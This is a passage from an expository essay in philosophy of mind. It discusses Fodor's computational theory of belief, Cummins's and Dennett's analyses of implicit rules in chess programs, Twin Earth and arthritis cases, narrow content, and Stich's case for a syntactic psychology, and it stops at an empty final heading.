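In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor replies by distinguishing a rule that a process follows from a thought that takes part in the process. The small machine that inferred that Mary swam had its rule built in, but it had to store the strings the rule worked on. Fodor thought that a chess program could have its rules built in too, but that it must explicitly represent actual and possible board positions because it computes with them. If the program never uses a sentence about getting the queen out early, it never has that thought, and Fodor's theory does not require it to contain the sentence. Chandler quotes Fodor's slogan for what the theory does require, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation".

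The same distinction explains why planets don't know Kepler's laws, although they move in accordance with them. No state that represents those laws helps to make the planets move. It is harder to tell whether people represent the rules they conform to. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* discusses a rule that cyclists apparently conform to, which is to turn the handlebars so that the curvature of the path is proportional to the angle of imbalance divided by the square of the speed. Fodor's theory allows that cyclists unconsciously represent this rule and use it to steer, but it also allows that they conform to it without representing it, as a falling stone conforms to the law of gravity.

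Fodor could treat the designer's remark as a loose way of talking. According to Chandler, Fodor compared "belief" with "water". People used to call many different liquids water, and H<sub>2</sub>O turned out to be what made them quench thirst. Pure H<sub>2</sub>O is now the core case, and we call the other liquids water only by extension. Similarly, Fodor thought that ascribing a belief explains behaviour only when there is an inner state with the right content.

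This reply could make Fodor's theory impossible to refute, because he could say that any belief without an inner sentence is not a core case. To avoid this, he needs an independent way to tell which thoughts take part in a process. With a chess program, we can look at how it chooses its moves.

### Four ways for the queen to come out

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) worked out several ways such a program might operate. He pointed out that what matters is whether the machine constructs or uses a sentence about the queen while it is running, not whether the program as written contains one. Suppose the program has a rule to adopt the goal of deploying its highest-rated piece in positions of a certain kind. If such positions usually arise early, when the queen is still on the board, the machine will regularly construct the goal of deploying its queen, although the rule does not mention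 the queen.

Cummins thought it all too likely that the program in Dennett's story worked like this, because it is easy to write such a program by accident. If so, the program is not a counterexample to Fodor, since it has an inner representation that means "deploy the queen" and moves the queen because of it. The designer's words still don't quite fit, because the machine has the goal of deploying its queen on each occasion but no general opinion that queens should come out early. Cummins found this possibility boring and went on to consider machines that never construct a goal about the queen.

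Information can be implicit in the order of a program's steps. Cummins gave the example of a program that looks for faults in circuits and checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is working, even if it has stored no record of this. Cummins called such information control-implicit, because it depends on how control passes from one instruction to the next.

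Suppose a chess program considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to more valuable ones only if it hasn't found an acceptable move. This order seems likely to keep the queen at home, but suppose the programmers designed the scoring of moves mainly for the later stages of the game and gave a lot of weight to aggression. Aggressive moves are hard to make in the opening, so the less valuable pieces score badly and the program gets to the queen much too soon. Cummins thought that this came close to Dennett's story, because the machine decides early in the game that only a queen move is aggressive enough, though it never has the goal of bringing its queen out early.

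Other information, which Cummins called domain-implicit, lies partly in a system's surroundings. He imagined giving someone directions to his house using only left and right turns and numbers of intersections and houses. Nobody could work out where he lives just by reading them; they would have to follow them on the streets or on a detailed map. If he also gave them directions to Paul's house, they couldn't tell from reading both sets whether he and Paul lived in the same place. But if they followed his directions and ended up at the bus depot, they could rightly complain that he had given them the wrong information.

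In chess, the opponent's play can have the same role as the streets. Suppose a program tries to control the centre of the board with poor tactics. Good opponents respond in similar ways each time, until the program can protect its knights only by bringing out its queen. Neither the program nor the programmer thinks the queen should come out early. Cummins pointed out that drawing out the queen is really the opponent's goal. He thought the designer's remark would be misleading about this program, though the early queen moves would still be a flaw in it.

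Alternatively, the programmer may have written an instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. In that case the programmer believed that the queen should come out early, and the machine behaves as if it believed this too. Cummins denied that the machine has this belief. He thought that it carries out the instruction without representing it, except in the trivial sense in which a rubber band represents the rule that it should stretch when pulled. The machine does represent where the pieces are and the fact that it is early in the game.

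Cummins argued that even if the instruction is written down inside the computer, perhaps on a disk, it is there for a different system to read, the interpreter that runs the chess program. If engineers built the chess player directly into circuits, it would play the same way without a written instruction.

Cummins agreed with Dennett that it is common and useful to describe machines in terms of information they don't explicitly represent. But he complained that Dennett's theory lets us do this without asking how the description relates to what the machine does represent. What a machine represents can matter even for prediction. The program that tries to control the centre might keep its queen at home against a weak opponent who didn't exploit its poor tactics. The program that considers its pieces in order would keep its queen at home whenever a less valuable piece had an aggressive enough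 move. The program with the written instruction would bring out its queen against anyone. The designer's remark therefore predicts the behaviour of some of these programs better than others, and someone who knew how they worked could predict when the remark would be wrong.

### Executing a rule and believing it

Cummins proposed three conditions for something to count as a system's knowledge or belief. The system must contain a representation of it while running and be able to use it as a premise in reasoning, and it must be open to assessment against evidence. For example, a chess program might represent the fact that a bishop is attacking its queen. It can combine this with other information to work out that the queen must move, and it can drop the representation once the bishop has gone. It can do neither with an instruction it only executes.

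Cummins illustrated the difference with a program that finds faults in appliances. Most of us believe that an appliance won't start if it isn't plugged in, and when one fails to start, we infer from this belief that we should check the plug. An expert doesn't need the inference, because she follows the rule that if an appliance doesn't start, she should find out whether it is plugged in. A program with this rule should be faster than one that reasons from the belief, and make different kinds of errors. Cummins allowed that the program knows what to do if the rule is in its memory, where it can consult it, but denied that it knows the rule if the rule is only an instruction it executes. He concluded that a program could diagnose faults without knowing the sorts of things that human experts know.

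Many people would say the program at least has procedural knowledge, because it knows *how* to find faults. Cummins replied that we don't say rubber bands know how to stretch. But the program, unlike a rubber band, represents a good deal about the appliance. Someone who says it knows how to find faults may just mean that it uses these representations well.

The three conditions are too strict because they rule out beliefs like the one about zebras and overcoats. Cummins could instead require only that a system be able to produce the representation when the system needs it as a premise. Such beliefs would then pass, but the program with the queen instruction would still fail because it cannot produce a sentence about when queens should come out.

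The condition about evidence is harder to apply. Suppose a program adjusts how it scores moves after each loss and eventually stops bringing its queen out early. Its losses have corrected the habit, although it never represented the habit as a rule. The same problem arises for chess-playing neural networks, which learn by many small adjustments. So a system's ability to use something as a premise seems a better guide to whether the system believes it.

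### Dennett's styles of representation

Dennett offered his own classification in "Styles of Mental Representation" (1982). According to the definition that Chandler quotes, a system represents something explicitly if the right place in the system contains a physical object, such as a string of symbols, that has an interpretation and some mechanism can read. A stored chess position is an example. The system represents implicitly whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. The starting position and the rules of chess imply whether White can force a win, so a program that stores them represents the answer implicitly, but no program can work it out. Dennett therefore distinguished what is merely implicit from what is potentially explicit, meaning what the system can derive, such as that it will lose a rook in two moves.

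Tacit representation is built into how a system works. A pocket calculator, for example, follows the laws of arithmetic without consulting any statement of them. Dennett thought tacit representation was more basic than the other kinds, a point he credited to Gilbert Ryle, because explicit representations do nothing unless the system is already built to use them, as the story of the tortoise showed. He admitted he had explained "tacit" only by impressions and examples. Chandler adds that Dennett tended not to say whether a system believes or desires what it tacitly represents, so calling the early queen moves tacit doesn't tell us whether the designer was right.

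In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher at Google DeepMind applies Dennett's idea to a more recent chess program, AlphaZero. If AlphaZero chooses a move because a long search found that it led to better positions on average, the program may contain no explicit statement of that reason. But the search works through representations of possible positions, which Fodor said a chess program needs. The example gives good grounds to doubt the claim that every reason for a move has its own inner sentence, but Fodor never made that claim.

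M. P. Smith criticised Dennett's classification in "Styles of computational representation", one of the 1988 commentaries on *The Intentional Stance*. Smith compared it with logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the machine searches for proofs. The best-known language for this is Prolog. Suppose we give it three lines:

1. The queen is safe if the queen is safe.
2. The queen is safe if no piece attacks it.
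3. No piece attacks the queen.

Lines 2 and 3 imply that the queen is safe. But Prolog tries the lines in order and follows each one as far as it can before trying the next. To prove that the queen is safe, it starts with line 1, which requires it to prove the same thing, so it goes back to line 1 and never reaches line 2. So the machine can't derive the conclusion, even though it is implicit in what the machine has stored.

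Smith pointed out that, conversely, an answer can be potentially explicit without being implicit. If we ask Prolog to add seven and five, it uses a built-in routine to get 12, even if none of its stored facts and rules imply anything about addition.

Smith's main objection was that "tacit" is ambiguous. American voters are represented in Washington, but this does not mean that Washington contains descriptions of them. A computer's arithmetic circuits represent the laws of arithmetic in a similarly weak sense. They do not contain a statement of those laws, just as a paper aeroplane does not contain a statement of the laws of aerodynamics. If this was all Dennett meant by "tacit", he had left out what computer scientists call procedural representation. A program represents a procedure in this way when it contains a rule that the programmer can identify as a more or less separate component,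 but the rule is neither in the program's database nor implied by anything there.

In one of Cummins's programs, the programmer wrote an instruction to deploy the queen early, and deleting it would probably stop the early queen moves. Another program goes through its pieces in order of value, so no single instruction is responsible for these moves. To stop them, the programmer would have to change the order or the scoring, which would affect how the program plays in general. So the written instruction is a distinct inner cause of the queen moves, as a realist about beliefs would want, but the program still can't use it as a premise.

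Smith also explained why it matters whether a system can use something as a premise. Dennett had imagined a bundle of routines, each triggered by a different cue. Smith objected that such routines have no way to connect with one another. If the system also has a database, one routine can store information there for the others to use. Suppose a chess program stored the sentence "Queens should come out early" in its database. It might then move a pawn to clear a path for its queen, or prepare for its opponent's queen to come out early. An instruction that only moves the program's own queen would not have these other effects, so we could look for them to find out whether a program believes that queens should come out early or just tends to bring its own out.

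### Could the program want it anyway?

Chandler thinks it would be clearer to say that the program *wants* to get its queen out early. On his account, an organism tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring about that outcome, but no inner state whose function is to trigger the trait. Some fungi, for example, trap roundworms in a loop that tightens when a worm rubs against it. The fungus has an inner state that registers the worm, but nothing like an inner desire to kill it. We still naturally say the fungus traps the worm because it wants to kill and eat it. Planets have no such desires, because their movements have no function.

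Chandler applies this account to the program that considers its pieces in order of value, which he takes to be designed to bring the queen out early. But in Cummins's example, the programmers thought this order would keep the queen at home, and the early queen moves were unintended. So by Chandler's own definition, the program does not want to get its queen out early. The program with the written instruction might, since its programmer meant it to bring out the queen. But if a programmer's purpose is enough to give a machine a desire, a manufacturer's should be too, and a rubber band would want to hold papers together.

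## Does what a person believes depend on the world outside the head?

If a machine's desires depend on its makers' purposes, two machines could work in exactly the same way and still have different desires. In the 1970s, philosophers described similar cases involving people, in which two people are exactly alike on the inside but seem to differ in what they mean or believe because their surroundings differ. These cases were a problem for Fodor, who thought that beliefs cause behaviour because of their form, and that their form is entirely inside the head.

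### The blocks that did not exist

According to the computational theory, mental processes have no access to semantic properties such as meaning, reference and truth. Fodor called this the formality condition and worked out its consequences in "Methodological Solipsism" (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He admitted he could not define "formal" exactly, because nobody had a complete list of semantic properties. Roughly, a formal process responds to the shapes of representations. Rotating a mental image could be a formal process, even though an image has no obvious grammar.

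Fodor asked his readers to think of the mind as a computer whose senses write symbols into its working memory. The symbols affect the computation only through their form, so it makes no difference whether they are true or where they come from. If Descartes's deceiving demon typed in the same symbols, the computation would be the same. A psychologist who wants to explain the computation can therefore ignore the person's surroundings.

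Fodor called this approach methodological solipsism. Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except oneself. Fodor did not believe it, but he recommended that psychologists work as if it were true.

Fodor thought that many researchers already worked this way. His example was a program by Terry Winograd that seemed to live among simple blocks. It could arrange them on request, report where they were, remember where they had been, and discuss its plans in something close to English. But the blocks did not exist, and the programmer had given the machine's memory the data it would have contained if they did. Fodor described the program as "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". All its beliefs about its surroundings were false, and this had no effect on how it worked.

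The formality condition leaves out much that we ordinarily think of as mental. A person can know something only if it is true, so Fodor concluded that there could be a psychology of belief but not of knowledge. Similarly, a person can see something only if it is there. For Fodor's psychologist, Macbeth is in the same mental state when he hallucinates a dagger as he would be if he saw one.

Fodor accepted these drawbacks because he thought that what people do depends on how they represent things to themselves. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. We can't predict much if we know only which woman he wanted to marry. We also need to know that he thought of her as Jocasta. "Jocasta" and "my mother" refer to the same woman, but they are different expressions in Oedipus's head, so they can have different effects.

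He also suspected that a mind could not work any other way. Suppose you have one rule to take an umbrella if it is raining, and another to take one if you believe it is raining. If you wrongly believe it is raining and take your umbrella, you have complied only with the rule about belief. But you have to go about following both rules in the same way, because all you can do to find out whether it is raining is form the best belief you can.

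### Water on Twin Earth

Fodor borrowed the name "methodological solipsism" from Putnam. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam used it for an assumption he wanted to attack, that being in a psychological state never requires anything to exist except the person in that state. He called states that meet this requirement narrow and all others wide. Jealousy, as we ordinarily understand it, is wide, because you can't be jealous of someone who doesn't exist. Putnam thought that three centuries of failed mentalistic psychology counted heavily against limiting psychology to narrow states. Fodor replied that he would be glad to have such failures, which he took to include the work of everyone from Locke and Kant to Freud and Chomsky.

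Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water". But the liquid is not H<sub>2</sub>O; it is a different chemical with a long and complicated formula that Putnam abbreviated as XYZ.

In 1750, nobody on either planet knew any of this chemistry. Putnam described a typical speaker on Earth, Oscar<sub>1</sub>, and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth, Oscar<sub>2</sub>, who has the same feelings and says the same things to himself. (People are largely made of water, so the duplicate could not be exact, but other examples avoid this difficulty.) Putnam held that Oscar<sub>1</sub>'s word "water" nevertheless referred to H<sub>2</sub>O and Oscar<sub>2</sub>'s to XYZ, and he concluded that "'meanings' just ain't in the head!" He reasoned that when we point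 to a glass and say "this is water", we mean to name that liquid and whatever else is the same liquid, and scientists may take a long time to discover what that includes.

Putnam's other examples depend on other people. He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Still, when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because some others in his language community could tell the difference. Similarly, someone can wear a gold ring and talk about gold without being able to test for it. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour.

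### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam treated the two Oscars as psychologically identical, even though their words meant different things. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that beliefs, like meanings, can depend on a person's surroundings, including how others in their community speak.

His example is a man with many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. The man believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than liver cancer. He also believes that he now has it in his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised but accepts this, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

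Burge then imagined the same man in a different community. He has the same body, diseases and sensations, and he has heard and spoken the same words at the same times. But the doctors and dictionaries in this community use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including the one in his thigh. The word therefore doesn't mean arthritis there, and the man has no other word that does. Burge concluded that he has no beliefs about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he expresses a different belief than in the original story, and in this community his belief is presumably true.

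One could reply that in both communities the man has a private concept that covers pains in the thigh. But then he would have been right about his thigh all along, and the doctor would have corrected only his choice of words. In Burge's story, the man gives up his view and looks for another explanation of the pain, which suggests that he thinks he was wrong about his illness. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, contends that the example does not come close to showing what either side has claimed.

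Burge's view is known as anti-individualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* defines it as the thesis that the natures of most representational mental states depend on things that the individual's body and other characteristics do not determine. According to *Must psychology be individualistic*, the corresponding view about meaning became the accepted one largely because of Putnam's and Burge's examples.

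### Stich's replica

Suppose someone makes an exact physical copy of you. In the same situation, you and your copy would presumably make the same movements. In *Autonomous psychology and the belief/desire thesis* (1978), Stich concluded that anything a psychologist uses to explain your behaviour must be something you share with your copy. He called this the principle of psychological autonomy.

Ordinary beliefs violate this principle. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, written a little over a decade after the original argument, Stich (2011) gives the example of his own belief that Eisenhower played golf, which is about the man whose hand he almost got to shake during the 1956 presidential election. His double on a distant planet also says "Eisenhower played golf" but is talking about a different statesman, so the double's belief could be false when Stich's is true. Because the two beliefs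 are about different people and can differ in truth, they seem to have different contents. If psychologists may use only what a person shares with a replica, then they may not use ordinary content. Stich took this as one reason for them to do without content altogether.

Psychologists could also divide the work, with some studying the computations in the head and others studying the relations between people and their surroundings that make a thought about water rather than XYZ. In 1980 Fodor thought that this was right in principle but had no practical hope of success. Scientific laws connecting people's thoughts with salt would have to describe salt as something like NaCl, not as what Granny likes with her herring, and we have that description only because of chemistry. A general science of how thoughts relate to their objects would need equally good descriptions of everything people think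 about, including pencils. It would therefore have to wait until the other sciences were finished, which Fodor took to mean waiting forever.

### Narrow content as a function

In *Psychosemantics*, Fodor accepted Stich's principle but argued that a person and a replica share a kind of content. He called it narrow content, to distinguish it from the ordinary, broad content that determines whether a belief is true. We can think of narrow content as what is left of broad content after we remove the contribution of the surroundings. Fodor preferred to define it as a mathematical function that takes a context as input and gives a broad content as output.

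Suppose that Fodor and his double on Twin Earth each think a thought that they would express by saying "Water is wet". If *f* is the narrow content of Fodor's thought, then:

- *f*(Earth) is a broad content that is true if and only if H<sub>2</sub>O is wet.
- *f*(Twin Earth) is a broad content that is true if and only if XYZ is wet.

The double's thought has the same narrow content, because the same function describes it. If each man had been in the other's context, the double's thought would have been about H<sub>2</sub>O and Fodor's about XYZ. Their thoughts differ in broad content only because their contexts differ. A thought about salt has a different narrow content, since on Earth its function yields a broad content about NaCl.

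The context must include at least some of the history that connects a person's thoughts with one liquid rather than the other, not just where he is at the moment. A traveller who landed on Twin Earth this morning would still be thinking about H<sub>2</sub>O when he remembered the lakes at home.

The word "I" works in a similar way. If Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill", Sam's thought is true if Sam is ill and Misha's is true if Misha is. Fodor had already noted in 1980 that we need some sense in which they believe the same thing to explain why they behave alike, as when each might go to bed. We would miss this similarity if we described their beliefs only as one about Sam and one about Misha.

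### Dennett's notional worlds

In his review of *Psychosemantics*, Dennett remarked that philosophers had often made this proposal before, and he pointed to his own "notional attitude psychology", presented in "Beyond Belief" (1982). Suppose we know everything about how an organism works inside but nothing about where it has lived. We could try to work out what sort of surroundings it is suited to deal with. Dennett called these surroundings the organism's notional world. We can describe a notional world without asking whether it exists, just as we can describe the world of a novel from the text without asking whether any of it happened.

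Winograd's program has a notional world that contains blocks, although its real surroundings contain none. Fodor himself had written that the program "lives in an entirely notional world". The two Oscars share a notional world in which a clear, drinkable liquid fills the lakes. Neither knows any chemistry, so their notional world leaves open whether the liquid is H<sub>2</sub>O or XYZ.

Fodor and Dennett agreed that two exact duplicates have something like content in common. Fodor attached it to particular inner representations, each with its own function from contexts to broad contents. Dennett described the whole organism at once, so he could apply his method to creatures that have no inner sentences. His method also leaves content less definite. Winograd's program, like the thermostat, can be interpreted in more than one way, since the shapes it kept track of could just as well be crates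 in a warehouse. Fodor wanted each representation to have a definite content, so he could not accept such alternatives as easily.

### What do the twins both think?

Many philosophers doubted that narrow content was really content, because it seems impossible to state. Fodor and his double are supposed to share a thought, but it can't be that water is wet, which the double has never thought, or that XYZ is wet, which Fodor has never thought. Fodor agreed that we can't express what they share, but thought we could "sneak up on" it by mentioning the English sentence "Water is wet".

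Stich thought Fodor could do better than this. Fodor could introduce the phrase "believes that [water is wet]", with square brackets, and apply it to everyone who believes that water is wet and to all their exact duplicates. Fodor and his double would then both believe that [water is wet].

This device has odd results. Suppose that people in the south of a country make pots from aluminium, while people in the north make them from molybdenum but call it "aluminium". Sam, a southerner who knows very little about metals, believes that pots are typically made of aluminium. His northern duplicate believes that they are typically made of molybdenum. According to Stich's definition, each of them believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich thought this was harmless, because we are meant to ignore the difference between the two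 metals when we read the bracketed sentences.

It is harder to see how narrow content fits Fodor's realism, which requires that beliefs can be true or false. Fodor wrote that narrow contents can be true or false only relative to a context. This may be enough, since a person's thought always occurs in some context. But then only the thought taken together with its context is true or false, not the narrow content that Fodor wanted psychologists to use.

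Stich's main objection was that narrow content groups together states that a computational psychologist needs to keep apart. Suppose a trusted friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both come to believe it, so by Stich's definition their beliefs have the same narrow content. But many sights and sounds would lead Stich to this belief and have no effect on Keller, so the two states have different causal roles.

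Kenneth Taylor suggested to Stich that Fodor's functions might distinguish Stich's beliefs from Keller's, because the beliefs might have different broad contents in some contexts. Stich replied that it was unclear what putting him in Keller's context would mean, and whether he would have to share her disabilities or her life history. If the functions did distinguish their beliefs, they might also distinguish the beliefs of people with much smaller differences, until only exact duplicates had the same narrow contents. Fodor could reply that psychologists sometimes want to ignore sensory differences. For example, if Stich and Keller were both allergic to cats, both would leave the room. But Fodor would still need a way to decide which differences to ignore.

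### Does psychology really ignore the surroundings?

All of this assumes that psychologists should count a person and a replica as the same. In "Individualism and Psychology" (1986), Burge argued that in practice psychologists don't do this. His main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which explains how the visual system gets from patterns of light on the retina to representations of edges, surfaces and shapes. The system relies on assumptions that are usually true in our surroundings, and the theory describes the system's states by what they normally represent there.

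Burge imagined a creature in which small shadows normally cause a certain visual state, though a crack of the same size occasionally causes it by mistake. In a world with different optical laws, cracks might normally cause this state, even if the creature were physically the same inside. Burge thought a theory of vision would then treat the state as representing cracks.

In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) rejects the idea that the causal powers of beliefs and desires depend only on what is in the head. In his example, Thrifty Theo wants to buy briquets for his grill but doesn't know that they are compressed coal dust. He finds a dealer in the phone book and buys some. If his community used "briquets" to name something else, Theo would have a different desire and would come home with something else. According to Lalor, the causal power of Theo's desire depends partly on the phone book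 and the dealer, without any mysterious action at a distance.

A defender of Stich's principle can accept everything in this story. In both communities Theo opens the phone book, drives to a shop and asks for "briquets", and the same inner states explain why he does so. The dealer and the community's language explain which thing he brings home. Theo's case therefore doesn't show that we need broad content to explain his movements. Burge's example is harder to answer this way, because Marr wanted to explain how people succeed in seeing what is in front of them, and such an explanation has to mention what is there.

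### Mistaking a horse for a cow

Even with a notion of narrow content, Fodor needed an account of broad content, because he had to explain what makes a thought on Earth a thought about H<sub>2</sub>O. He wanted a causal account.

The simplest causal theory is that an inner symbol stands for whatever causes it to occur. This makes mistakes impossible. Suppose that on a dark night you see a horse and think, "There's a cow." A horse has caused your "cow" symbol, so on this theory the symbol stands for cows and for horses on dark nights, and your thought is true.

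Fodor's solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, was that mistaken uses of a symbol depend on correct uses but not the reverse. Horses sometimes cause your "cow" symbol only because cows cause it and some horses look like cows in the dark. If cows did not tend to cause the symbol, horses would not cause it either. But if you became better at recognising horses at night, so that they no longer caused it, cows still would.

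Dennett's review quotes the full theory, which Fodor named the Slightly Less Crude Causal Theory of Content. Applied to cows, it states that a symbol means *cow* if two conditions hold as a matter of natural law:

1. Cows always cause the symbol when they leave traces that affect the thinker's senses and the thinker is in the best position to pick up those traces.
2. If anything other than a cow causes the symbol, it does so only because cows do, and not the other way round.

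Fodor meant these conditions to be sufficient for the symbol to mean *cow*, and he wanted to state them without using any notion of meaning, function or purpose. Dennett doubted that he had succeeded, because the theory mentions an intact organism in optimal conditions. We seem to need some idea of what the senses are for before we can say which conditions are optimal for them.

Dennett also thought the theory conflicted with Fodor's account of Twin Earth. If some XYZ found its way to Earth, it would cause Fodor's "water" symbol because of how it looks and tastes, not because H<sub>2</sub>O causes the symbol too. XYZ's link to the symbol would therefore not depend on H<sub>2</sub>O's link in the way the horse's link depends on that of cows, so the symbol should mean "H<sub>2</sub>O or XYZ". By the same reasoning, so should the symbol of Fodor's double. The two men would then share even their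 broad contents, and the example would no longer show that narrow content is necessary.

Fodor could answer that if we learned to tell the two liquids apart, we would stop using "water" for XYZ but keep using it for H<sub>2</sub>O, which would restore the asymmetry. This is plausible for people who mean to use the word for a single kind of liquid. But that intention already has content, so Fodor would have to explain our behaviour without relying on it.

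Dennett's other complaint was about a child who recognises his father and uses the word "father" but shows no sign of understanding "male" or "parent". Dennett thought the child could acquire the adult concept gradually, as he learned more. Fodor held that there is a fact about which concept the child has, regardless of what the child can do with it. The child may already have the concept of a male parent without being able to access the concepts "male" and "parent" within it.

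### Fodor without narrow content

By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had given up narrow content. Brook and Stainton (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, explain that he kept the computational theory but now held that content consists entirely of relations between the head and the world. He therefore had to explain how computations could stay coordinated with something outside the head.

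Fodor answered that the form of an inner symbol need only be a reliable guide to its content, even if exceptions are possible. Similarly, paper that looks like a dollar bill is not guaranteed to be one, but it usually is, because the police stop counterfeiters. Twin Earth shows that duplicates could have thoughts with different contents, but Fodor thought that there was no such planet and that nothing like it would arise under laws close to ours, so he now believed that psychologists could ignore it.

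Fodor now held that the thought that Oedipus was marrying Jocasta and the thought that he was marrying his mother had the same content and differed only in form. He treated Oedipus's failure to realize that Jocasta was his mother as an accident. He argued that such failures must be rare, because people who regularly failed to notice that two names they used stood for the same thing could not plan successfully.

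Brook and Stainton pointed out that Fodor had promised mechanisms that would do for content what the police do for dollar bills, but had mostly explained why he did not need them. They also thought he underrated the appeal of narrow content, since it seems to us that our thoughts would stay the same if our surroundings changed, and that we know what we are thinking without investigating what caused the thought.

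One of Quine's examples forced Fodor to add a test to his causal account of content. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an attached ear. Because the two always occur together, causal connections alone can't determine which of them "rabbit" stands for. Fodor suggested finding out whether the speaker would ever accept that the same thing is "a rabbit and a front half of a rabbit". Someone who means whole rabbits never will, but someone who means parts sometimes will, because an ear is part of both the rabbit and its front half. This test distinguishes the two meanings, but it depends on which inferences the speaker accepts, and Fodor had wanted to keep inferences out of his account.

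## Could psychology drop content and keep only syntax?

Fodor spent years looking for a kind of content that psychology could use. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich argued that psychologists didn't need one, because they could explain thinking by the form of inner states alone. The replica argument was part of his case, and much of the rest depended on an account of what we do when we say what someone believes.

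### Comparing other people's beliefs with our own

Suppose you tell a friend that Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter of the book, Stich suggests that you are claiming that Andrea has a belief and also putting on a very short play, in which you act the part of someone saying "Lead floats on mercury". The play shows your friend that you mean a belief similar to the one that would lead you to say those words sincerely. Stich adapted this idea from Davidson, who thought that the word "that" in such reports points to the words after it, much as it points to a gesture in "The sergeant went like *that*".

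Stich once hoped to define what it takes for two beliefs to have the same content. He gave up because he came to think that we judge only how similar beliefs are, and that we compare them in three main ways:

1. Causal pattern: whether the same things would produce the two beliefs, and whether the beliefs would lead to similar inferences and behaviour.
2. Surrounding beliefs: whether the two people have similar beliefs about related matters. Stich called this ideological similarity.
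3. Reference: whether the two beliefs are about the same things.

How much each of these counts depends on the context. Stich compared this with asking whether the USSR was more like Canada or Cuba. The natural answer is Canada if we have been discussing climate, and Cuba if we have been discussing politics. Suppose Boris and Marie both say abstract art is bourgeois. They agree about what is bourgeois but have very different ideas of abstract art. We may say they share a belief, unless their disagreement about abstract art matters to the conversation.

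The three kinds of similarity can also conflict. In one of Stich's stories, a dying American spy tells Edgar, an FBI agent, that Boris Nogoodnik attacked him. The spy means a KGB man of that name. But the KGB man has planted clues that point to an innocent émigré with the same name, and Edgar, who had never heard of either man, follows them to the émigré's house. Although Edgar learned the name from someone talking about the KGB man, we would still say he believes the émigré did it, because his beliefs about the killer's address, car and cigarettes all fit the émigré.

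### Did Mrs T still believe that McKinley was assassinated?

Stich's main example of the importance of surrounding beliefs comes from another chapter, *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*. Mrs T worked for his family when he was a child. The 1901 assassination of President William McKinley had shocked her deeply when she was a young woman, and she still often talked about it in her sixties. In her seventies her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever, but her memory was failing. At first she forgot things like where she had left her knitting. Later she could not remember how the Senate differed from the House, or who George Washington was.

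Stich asked Mrs. T, a few weeks before her death, what had happened to McKinley, and she answered that he was assassinated. But she could not tell him whether McKinley was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether she herself had died. Nearly everyone Stich told about the case said that by then she no longer believed that McKinley was assassinated.

Mrs T's case is a problem for functionalists who classify a belief only by what would cause it and what it would cause. Stich asked his readers to imagine that beliefs are sentences on a tiny screen in the head, and that Mrs T's illness erased them one by one without affecting how she reasoned. He admitted that this idealised her illness. The sentence "McKinley was assassinated" is still on her screen, and if someone restored the others, it would interact with them as it did before. Its causal role is therefore unchanged, so these functionalists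 have to say that she still has the belief.

We can't say exactly when she lost the belief. It gradually became less like ours as she forgot more. Stich also saw no natural point at which a child learning physics stops merely repeating that E = mc² and starts believing it.

Stich then invented a sequel in which Mrs T sees her husband apparently receiving painful electric shocks. An experimenter tells her that she can stop them by pressing the red button if McKinley was assassinated, or the green button if he was not. She rushes to the red button. Stich thought we could hardly avoid saying that she presses it because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. Her memory is no better than in the first story, but our interest has shifted from what she has forgotten to what she can infer.

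Stich's evidence was his own judgments about such cases and those of people he asked. Hewson later studied the ordinary concept of belief experimentally and reported that the concept is narrow, not broad as Stich had claimed. If this is right, reference matters less to most people than Stich thought. But Hewson's finding does not affect what Stich concluded from Mrs T, because the beliefs she had lost were all inside her head.

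### Why Stich thought belief unfit for science

If Stich's account is right, whether Mrs T counts as believing that McKinley was assassinated depends on the conversation. He concluded that psychologists should not use such descriptions in their laws. A law about people who believe that *p* is not much use if the people it covers change with the topic of conversation.

One objection is that some reports of belief are very precise. Stich replied that context can make a comparison precise too. A gallery visitor's remark that two portraits are very similar would still be true if one of them lacked its earrings. But an expert comparing a Rembrandt with a forgery would not call them very similar if the forger had left out the earrings.

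This defends his account of everyday talk well but weakens his conclusion about science, because psychologists could agree on a fixed standard of comparison for their own work. Stich could answer that if they set aside reference and surrounding beliefs, only causal pattern would be left, and they would be classifying inner states much as he wanted.

Stich's other complaint was that we ascribe beliefs to others by comparing them with ourselves. According to Aydede's *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* (1998), Stich thought that a psychology based on content would miss generalisations about young children, people from very different cultures, people with perceptual or cognitive disabilities, and higher animals. If a child is too unlike us for us to put her beliefs into words, we can't apply to her a law about people who believe that *p*, even if her mind works by the same principles as ours.

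Aydede, like Fodor and Devitt, thinks that Stich confused beliefs with reports of beliefs. On this view, our reports may be vague and depend on context while the beliefs themselves have definite contents. Stich denied that common sense recognises any content apart from our ways of describing a belief. To ascribe content to a belief, he wrote, is "simply to describe it in a certain way". Fodor meant his causal theory to show that there is more to content than this, by fixing what a symbol stands for whether or not anyone reports it. Stich's argument therefore depends on the case against theories like Fodor's.

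### Laws about formulas

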